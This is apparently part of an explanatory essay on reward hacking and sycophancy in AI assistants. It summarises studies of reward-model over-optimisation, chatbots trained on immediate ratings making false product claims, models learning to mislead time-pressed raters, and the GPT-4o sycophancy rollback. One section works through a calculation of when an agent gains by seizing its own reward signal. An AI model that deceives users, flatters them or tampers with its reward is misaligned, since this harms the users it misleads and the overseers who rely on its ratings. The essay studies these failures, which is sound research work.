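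Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of predictors whose scores the assistant averages. With four predictors that make independent errors of the ordinary size, the highest-scoring of 100 listings is worth 2.24 instead of 1.77, but only 1.97 if the errors of any two predictors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging doesn't correct for fake reviews that affect all four predictors in the same way. Independence is hard to get in practice, and Gao and colleagues mention "substantial correlation" between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human raters.

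### When pleasing features crowd out useful ones

A score with no random error can also mislead if it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the score.

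Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The system then shifts resources towards the two that count:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first both columns rise, so anyone checking the score against true utility would conclude that it works. After the halfway point, each further gain in the score lowers true utility. An assistant writing to the traveller faces a similar limit, since each sentence of reassurance takes up space that could have gone to a warning about the nightclub.

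Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, enough optimisation of any fixed score that omits something drives true utility as low as you like. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the floor at zero keeps the damage small. The result holds for any optimisation algorithm, so a better one doesn't help.

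More recently, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a related result for AI agents. It assumes, among other things, that quality has many dimensions, evaluation is finite and resources are limited. Under these assumptions, an optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation doesn't cover, whichever training method developers use. Much of this result is already built into the assumptions, and a user could still be better off overall even if the agent put too little effort into, say, documentation. But the proof does imply that switching to a different method of training on ratings would not remove the problem by itself.

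Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the system to hold everything outside the score constant, so that gains in the score are real gains. This is hard because the list of things to hold constant is long and partly unknown. The second is for people to keep updating the score so that it covers what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. In the table, an update at the halfway point would have prevented all the damage.

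### The over-optimisation formulas

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can optimise a reward model before the true score falls. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept a tenth of these for testing, trained smaller reward models on the rest, and then optimised GPT-3-type language models against the smaller models.

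To measure optimisation pressure, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised model behaves exactly like the starting model and grows as it moves away. If the starting model gives reply *x* the probability π₀(*x*) and the optimised model gives it π(*x*), then:

KL = Σₓ π(*x*) log(π(*x*) / π₀(*x*))

The distance *d* is the square root of this number. For best-of-*n*, where the system writes *n* replies and picks the one with the highest score, KL is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score *R*, set to zero for the starting model, followed a different curve for each method:

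- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α is the early rate of improvement per unit of distance in the best-of-*n* case, and β determines how fast over-optimisation reduces that rate. Both depend on the method and on the smaller reward model. The best-of-*n* curve peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero, which is at *d* = α/(2β). The gold score is α²/(4β) at that distance, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance.

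With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 replies. Picking the best of just four already gives a gain of 0.67, more than half the peak. The gain would fall to zero only at about 200 billion replies. Training can reach much larger values of *d*, and Gao and colleagues found that KL grew with roughly the square of the number of training steps.

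Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data generally helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps.

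These results come from 2022 models and use a reward model in place of people, so they leave out the gap between what raters say and what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, found part of the same pattern in methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

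The cause of the decline is less settled. Kwa and colleagues point out that independent, light-tailed errors should not produce a decline, yet the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value, so the features that earn a reply an undeserved score also tend to make it worse.

Collecting new human judgements during training should help. If developers retrain the reward model *k* times, the formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, assuming α and β stay the same. Model outputs are not a substitute for new judgements. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an OpenAI reward model that scored replies higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it began to mention them, OpenAI used those outputs to train new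 models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

### Penalties for moving away

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from its starting point, so that the model stays close to that point. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like stopping early. With the penalty, training ended closer to the starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without it. They warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings.

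Kwa and colleagues show why a KL penalty can fail altogether when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one reply in a million is nonsense that scores 1,000 points. A model that gives this reply 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 at a KL of only 0.08, so the penalty hardly discourages the nonsense. By comparison, picking the best of 100 hotels raised the score by 3.55 at a KL of 3.6.

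*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a correlated proxy as a score that has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward on the situations and actions that arise under some base policy, meaning a system's usual way of behaving. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive as people normally do. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves fast while the cars behind them never get on.

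The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure the gains in true reward and in the proxy in standard deviations under the base policy. Then:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) · (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²))

The last term contains the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over the new policy's actions, minus 1. It increases much more than KL when actions that used to be rare become common. For the nonsense reply, χ² is about 100.

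STaRS predicts satisfaction with AI overviews, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings. If a proxy has that correlation with true reward, and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation at a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.24 standard deviations. At a χ² of 2, the same rise in the proxy does not guarantee any true gain, so a modest correlation justifies only a little optimisation.

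Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in several simulations. The chatbot column again uses a large reward model as the truth:

| Policy | Chatbot replies | Insulin control, in thousands | Pandemic restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| χ² penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
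| χ² penalty on situations and actions | same as above | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | – | −43.4 | −2.65 |

For the chatbot, a penalty prevented a loss of about 7 points but produced a gain of only about half a point. The advantage of χ² over KL is 0.13, smaller than the spread of the KL results between training runs. What the penalty covered mattered more in longer tasks. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the situations the policy reaches catches this, and it recovered 86% of the possible improvement in insulin control but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. These results also use the best penalty strength for each case, which a developer who can't observe the true reward would have trouble finding.

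Other work tries to correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy repaired with feedback is no longer hackable as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. Asking a model not to hack the reward is less promising. MIRI's report includes a test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

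### Means mistaken for ends

A learner can misread a person's preferences even when the person makes no mistakes in choosing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream. People compare options by the reward in them and by what they expect to follow. Standard reward learning assumes they consider only the first, so it doesn't distinguish between Alice's two possible motives.

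Marklund and colleagues use a three-state model to show how badly this can turn out. A common state gives a reward of 0, an intermediate state gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward *M*. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It can then stay in the intermediate state or go on to the goal, which sends it back to the common state.

Let *M* be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on needs 102 steps on average for a full round and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learner assigns the intermediate state +1 instead of −1 because people are pleased to reach it. By that measure, a full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there for good, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

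Even a slightly wrong learned reward can lead to the worst outcome. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward conflates means and ends if, apart from scale, it is a weighted average of the true reward and the value of each state, which is the reward a person can expect from there on. Any fixed weight on value, however small, leads to the worst outcome if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. They also prove that when people compare single steps by what they expect to follow, standard reward learning recovers only the value. With longer sequences, it recovers a mixture of reward and value.

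Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues give a more practical, hypothetical example. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by having patients resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist trained on experts' choices between transcripts could learn to value the one-minute successes for their own sake. It would get no more reward once a cured patient left, so it would maximise its reward by repeating the first exercise forever.

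The danger is greatest when the goal is hard to revisit and it is easy to stay in a promising but unrewarding state. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for their small model, and they expect their definition to be too strict for real systems. A company would also notice a therapist that never cures anyone, although fixing that might leave the system stuck at another intermediate step.

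A penalty on actions may not help much here, because each repeated session looks like a normal early session. A penalty on situations should do better, since human therapists don't spend all their time on the first exercise. A more direct remedy is to model people's expectations separately from their rewards, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the two perfectly.

The hotel assistant could fail in the same way. The traveller is pleased to read that it has found three promising hotels, because she expects a booking to follow. If developers train the assistant on her reactions to each message, it may learn to send more progress reports and delay the booking, because booking ends the conversation. A confirmed booking is a crude measure of what she wants, but the assistant can't score well on it just by making progress.

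## Ratings given before the outcome is known

A traveller who rates her assistant on Monday for a room she will sleep in on Friday is rating a forecast, and most of what she knows about the room comes from the assistant. Her Monday score is called a foresight rating, to distinguish it from the hindsight rating she would give on Saturday, after the stay.

The assistant can raise the Monday score by finding a better room or by describing the same room more favourably. The second is often easier, and training on foresight ratings rewards both.

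### What each rating rewards

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this into a formula. They look at what happens to the user after the conversation ends, at time *k*. Let *sₜ* be the state of the world at time *t*, *aₜ* what she does then, and *r* how good that is for her, given her preferences θ. Her utility over the next *N* steps is:

U = Σₜ γᵗ · *r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*; θ), for *t* from *k* to *k* + *N*

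The factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, but there are two ways to estimate it:

- **Foresight value:** the average of U over the states of the world that the user believes possible after the conversation.
- **Hindsight value:** the average of U over the states that a separate world model predicts. A world model is a model of what is likely to happen, and its designers can keep the conversation out of its input.

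Suppose a room has a 40% chance of being quiet. A quiet stay is worth +1 to the traveller, a noisy one −1, and not booking 0. The assistant can report the odds correctly or claim that the room is quiet. If it claims the room is quiet, the traveller thinks a quiet night is 90% likely.

| Assistant's description | Her estimate of a quiet night | Her decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
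| Correct | 0.4 | Doesn't book | 0 | 0 |
| Too favourable | 0.9 | Books | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The false claim gains 0.8 under the foresight value and loses 0.2 under the hindsight value. It still affects the hindsight value by persuading her to book, but it no longer affects the value assigned to the booking itself.

Liang and colleagues stress that the world model doesn't have to be accurate, because the assistant can't influence its errors by talking to the user. That removes one incentive to mislead her, but the errors can still cause harm. If the world model assigned a probability of 0.6 to a quiet night, a booking would be worth +0.2, and training would reward the assistant for getting her to book, even if that took a false claim.

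### A shop with hidden product features

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with shopping chatbots. Each customer chose among three products, such as televisions, or bought nothing. Every product had a price and eight features that only the chatbot could see. The customer had one absolute requirement and sometimes also wanted the lowest price.

The score for true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. If the product has the feature, the score is the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. In one case, the customer needed 8K resolution. Two televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77. The third television cost $1,010, and its description did not include the resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed it had 8K, and the customer bought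 it.

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the chatbots. The larger Llama-3.1-70B served as the simulated customer, the rater and the world model, so no human supplied ratings for the training. For each task, they collected 11,000 comparisons in which the customer visited two stores and picked the one with the better service. In the version they call RLHF, the customer picked right after the conversations, while in the hindsight version the customer first learned whether the purchased product met the requirement.

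These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings, directly on the comparisons | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate ratings, through a reward model | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, directly on the comparisons | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, through a reward model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, through a reward model, with the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

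Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed and would have done better to buy nothing. Their ratings were still nearly perfect, a clear example of Goodhart's law. Hindsight training raised utility above zero even when a much weaker model predicted the outcomes. A score of 0.18 is still modest, although even a perfect chatbot would average less than 1 because sometimes no available product has the required feature.

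The same pattern appeared when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. It also appeared in tests unrelated to shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after hindsight training.

Hindsight training did not eliminate one kind of misleading answer, because a rating given after the outcome can reflect only the faults that the outcome reveals. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $770 and $950, but the hindsight-trained chatbot claimed that only the $950 machine was suitable, and the customer bought it. He later learned that its racks were adjustable, but he did not learn about the cheaper machine.

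### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other trained with hindsight. Participants got a shopping requirement, asked about the feature or the price, received replies the chatbot had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

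| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

With about 100 people per chatbot, chance alone could easily produce the 0.05 difference in immediate ratings, whereas the 1.06 difference in hindsight ratings is more than five times its standard error. A company that collected only immediate ratings would therefore conclude that the two chatbots were equally good, even though buyers returned products nearly three times as often with one as with the other. Immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility among users of the chatbot with more returns, but they did among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot, presumably because people who had received accurate answers could judge how useful the chatbot was.

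The study provides less direct evidence about real purchases. Nobody spent their own money or lived with the product, and there were only ten scenarios. The experimenters chose the requirement and set the penalty for a missing feature equal to the gain from the best purchase. Buyers gave their second rating just after learning whether the product met that requirement, so the hindsight rating and the utility score partly measure the same thing. A real television can also disappoint in ways nobody listed. The models were small even for 2025, and a stronger chatbot might mislead people less often or more skilfully.

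People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so they had no way to find out whether a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether their simulated customer behaved like real ones. In ten training scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the model's preferred store always matched the majority's. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 20 attempts.

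### Raters who are persuaded by wrong answers

The shoppers couldn't see the product, so it isn't surprising that a false description fooled them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied raters who had the evidence but little time to use it. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Raters earned more money for correct judgements.

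Wen and colleagues compared the same models before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general comparisons of chatbots. For programming they had noticed that raters mostly write a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points and barely changed how often the answers were correct. The raters also accepted more of the wrong answers:

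| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the programs had become harder to read, so they had to rely on testing, and wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote. On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments became internally consistent.

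Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a simpler explanation for part of this. The training program cut each story to a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of its usual length. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text didn't contain the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model can't check its answers, so training can only teach the model to sound right.

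Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general comparisons, but gave both models the full story and switched to the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it did little better than guessing, but reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, as it had originally. So the cut stories explain why the model failed to learn the task, but the misleading behaviour also depended on the older model or on other details of the set-up.

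Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. Their criticism of the programming task is milder. The training program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and its limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues replied that people also have limited information when they evaluate such systems in practice. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, where developers pay annotators to judge answers.

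The human results still show that a model trained on a badly informed judge's ratings can also mislead a better informed judge, since the human raters had the passage and the reward model did not. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training on ratings produces such a model, because when a system can give correct answers, doing so is often the easiest way to get high ratings. This objection applies less to Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot, which made false claims even though it had the correct table of features. But its rater couldn't see that table, so both experiments rewarded claims that the judge giving the reward could not check.

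### Slower work that felt faster

People can misjudge a benefit even after the work is finished. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. They randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Beforehand, they predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

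In one sense these were hindsight ratings, since the developers had seen the finished code and spent the hours working on it. But they didn't know how long the same task would have taken them without AI, and they couldn't have found out by waiting. Unlike the shoppers, who needed only one fact about the product, they needed a comparison, which the trial could supply only by averaging over many tasks. It is unclear why their guesses were so far off. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial doesn't fully explain it.

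The 19% applies to early-2025 tools, and METR has since tried to update it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial that began in August 2025. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for ten developers from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

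METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One wrote that he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its trial can't show how much.

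Surveys have selection problems too, even though respondents don't have to give up AI to take part. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and METR warns that those who took part may not be typical. By the median estimates, AI had increased their speed by a factor of 3 but the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes some low-value tasks quick enough to be worth starting, such as building an interactive dashboard that a researcher would otherwise have done without.

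Respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. They were different people answering a question about value, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But METR has doubts about the answers. Its staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could find public results for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

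A developer may also be pleased with an agent's code before a colleague has reviewed it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 companies. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the companies' software output did not rise as much. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and more code updates needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software. A satisfaction predictor trained on the developer's first reaction would not account for the reviewer's extra work.

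### When a later rating is worth the wait

A hotel stay suits a later rating because, within days, the guest has experienced the outcome herself and can easily tell whether the hotel was quiet. Courses and career advice suit one much less, because most of their benefit comes years later and has many other causes.

Liang and colleagues give a bound that shows how much a wait can achieve. Suppose developers compare two assistants by what has happened to users up to step *N*. The part they haven't seen yet can change the difference in utility by at most:

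γᴺ⁺¹ · (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 − γ)

If each step is a day with a reward between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, the later days could shift the comparison by up to 9 points when *N* is 0, 4.3 after a week and 0.4 after a month. If γ is 0.999, as it might be for career advice, the maximum shift is 999 points at the start and still 969 after a month. These are worst cases, and they assume that the user correctly judges what she has seen so far, but the developers in METR's trial show that she may not.

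Waiting for the outcome also makes the data older. The reward models that Meta trained for its AI characters did no better than chance on conversations from the following three months. If an outcome takes three months to appear, some users will have left by then, and ratings from the rest may describe a version of the system they no longer have.

For some tasks, collecting real outcomes is unacceptable whatever the delay. A developer can't let patients follow bad medical advice to find out how they rate it afterwards. Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes partly for this reason. A simulation is quick and harms nobody, but it contains only the consequences that its designers anticipate or its world model predicts.

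For tasks that need judgement more than time, a more careful rater takes the place of waiting. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five people working without a time limit provided the correct answers. Wen and colleagues consider that kind of expert judgement too expensive to use for training at scale. Randomised trials are even more expensive, and METR expects their cost to rise because doing tasks without AI takes more and more extra effort.

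Testing a chatbot takes fewer hindsight ratings than training one. With the averages and spreads from the study of 200 shoppers, about 30 hindsight ratings per chatbot would be enough to put the difference between the two chatbots at three standard errors. Immediate ratings would need about 7,000 per chatbot, and would then rank the wrong chatbot higher. Training a reward model usually takes thousands of comparisons, so a company with a few hundred hindsight ratings might use them to check its chatbot and keep training on faster signals. If hindsight ratings fall while immediate ones rise, the company should stop training on the immediate ones.

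An assistant that has to book on Monday, before the guest rates the stay on Saturday, can try to predict that rating. Its designers would train a predictor to estimate the ratings earlier guests gave after their stays. They would also have to give it the listing, the map and other guests' complaints, because a false promise of a quiet room can't be distinguished from a true one from the conversation alone.

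## Raising satisfaction by flattering or changing the user

A traveller's rating can mislead even when she gives it after her stay, because the assistant may have raised it by changing what she wants instead of finding her a better hotel. Suppose she wants a quiet hotel and the assistant can't find one, so it spends the week before the trip telling her that early nights are for dull people and that a city only comes alive after midnight. She stays above a nightclub, has a wonderful time and gives five stars. Her hindsight rating doesn't reveal the problem, because she knows the outcome and likes it.

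### Training a machine on smiles

In a 2001 column called *Super-Intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make very powerful machines safe. Designers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build that ability into more powerful machines as their source of reward, so the machines would learn to do whatever made people happy.

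Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute now called MIRI, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a powerful optimiser would produce the signs of happiness. One trained on pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, which take far less material to make than people do.

Hibbard had already answered a draft of the essay in 2006. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that no human mistakes a molecular smiley face for a happy person. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that a recogniser's accuracy on familiar examples doesn't settle how it will classify things nobody has seen yet, and that a powerful machine can create such things. Manheim and Garrabrant later named this mechanism extremal Goodhart.

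Hibbard's answer is fairly convincing about the smiley faces, but better recognition only protects against fake signs of happiness. A machine could also get real smiles by drugging people, and even a perfect recogniser of happiness would reward it for that.

Hibbard later revised his proposal in *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012), where the agent computes the value of an outcome from its model of the world instead of directly from its sensors. Holding a smiley face in front of its own camera would gain it nothing, since its model would contain no more happy people than before. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that people at one time should judge outcomes at another time. If the judges are people as they were before the machine acted, drugging them afterwards doesn't make their verdict more favorable.

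### Control over the signal

The smiley faces are an example of a general problem. A reward comes from a source, such as a sensor, a program or a person pressing a button. An agent that chooses actions by how much reward it expects to receive has a reason to take over that source, or feed it false evidence, whenever this would bring more reward than doing the job. Researchers call this wireheading or reward tampering.

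Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 on 80% of steps by doing its job. It could instead spend ten steps earning nothing while it takes control of the signal, and then receive 1 on every step. If it discounts each later step by a factor γ, the two plans are worth:

- Doing the job: 0.8 / (1 − γ)
- Seizing the signal: γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ)

Seizing the signal is better when γ¹⁰ is above 0.8, which means γ is above about 0.978 and the planning horizon is longer than about 45 steps. A shorter horizon discourages slow schemes, but not lies that please the user immediately.

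A chatbot can learn to flatter or change its users without planning to. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, including behaviour that earned it by influencing the person who gives it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argue that a system trained to maximise a signal therefore has an incentive to influence the signal's source by any means available. When developers train on user ratings, that source is the user. The system must first happen to produce the rewarded behaviour, so we can't predict from this argument how often it will appear in practice.

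### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

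The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can make a flattering reply score higher than a candid one. Suppose the primary signal gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the predicted user ratings are 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.1 on user ratings and the rest on the primary signal, the candid reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. With a weight of 0.4 on user ratings, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply wins whenever that weight is above one third, even though both signals' scores stay the same.

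OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and included no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that these ratings probably amplified the shift and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Meta's chatbot became warmer and less helpful when trained on heart reactions. This is clearer evidence of how such a signal affects a chatbot, because Meta varied only the weight given to the hearts.

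OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the fault. Its offline tests of behaviour looked good, but none of those that could delay a launch measured sycophancy. Users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to help, since flattery raises the approval it measures. Cursor's argument that real users expose reward hacks also applies poorly to flattery, because people have less reason to complain about praise than about broken code. But OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release, partly from user feedback, so flattery this blatant does put people off. A milder version might have stayed in place much longer.

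OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help when people tire of flattery or discover that it harmed them, but not in the case of the traveller, who is as pleased a month later as she was on Saturday.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattery about a person's conduct is harder to notice than a false statement because there is usually no answer to look up. It can even take the form of disagreement, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that she did what was right for her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this kind of flattery social sycophancy. They measured how often 11 models approved of what people said they had done or planned to do, and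 compared the models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice.

Reports of the result differ in their units. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* says that models approved 49% more often than people, but also gives gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points for individual models. The journal article gives 48% in one place and 49% in another. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), human advisers approved in 39.1% of cases and the models in 77.2% to 94.3%, with an average of 87.4%. The average gap is therefore about 48 percentage points, and the models approved more than twice as often as people did.

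These percentages exclude replies that took no explicit stance, which made up 69% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of each model's. Counting those replies, the models openly approved in 25% of cases on average, compared with 12% for people, and openly disapproved in only 3%, compared with 19% for people. So the models differ from people at least as much in how rarely they disapprove as in how often they approve. The human advice came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than what a friend would say.

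Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The human figure is zero only because the researchers chose posts with that verdict. A model that often disagreed with the forum for reasons unrelated to flattery would also score badly, since any disagreement would favour the writer.

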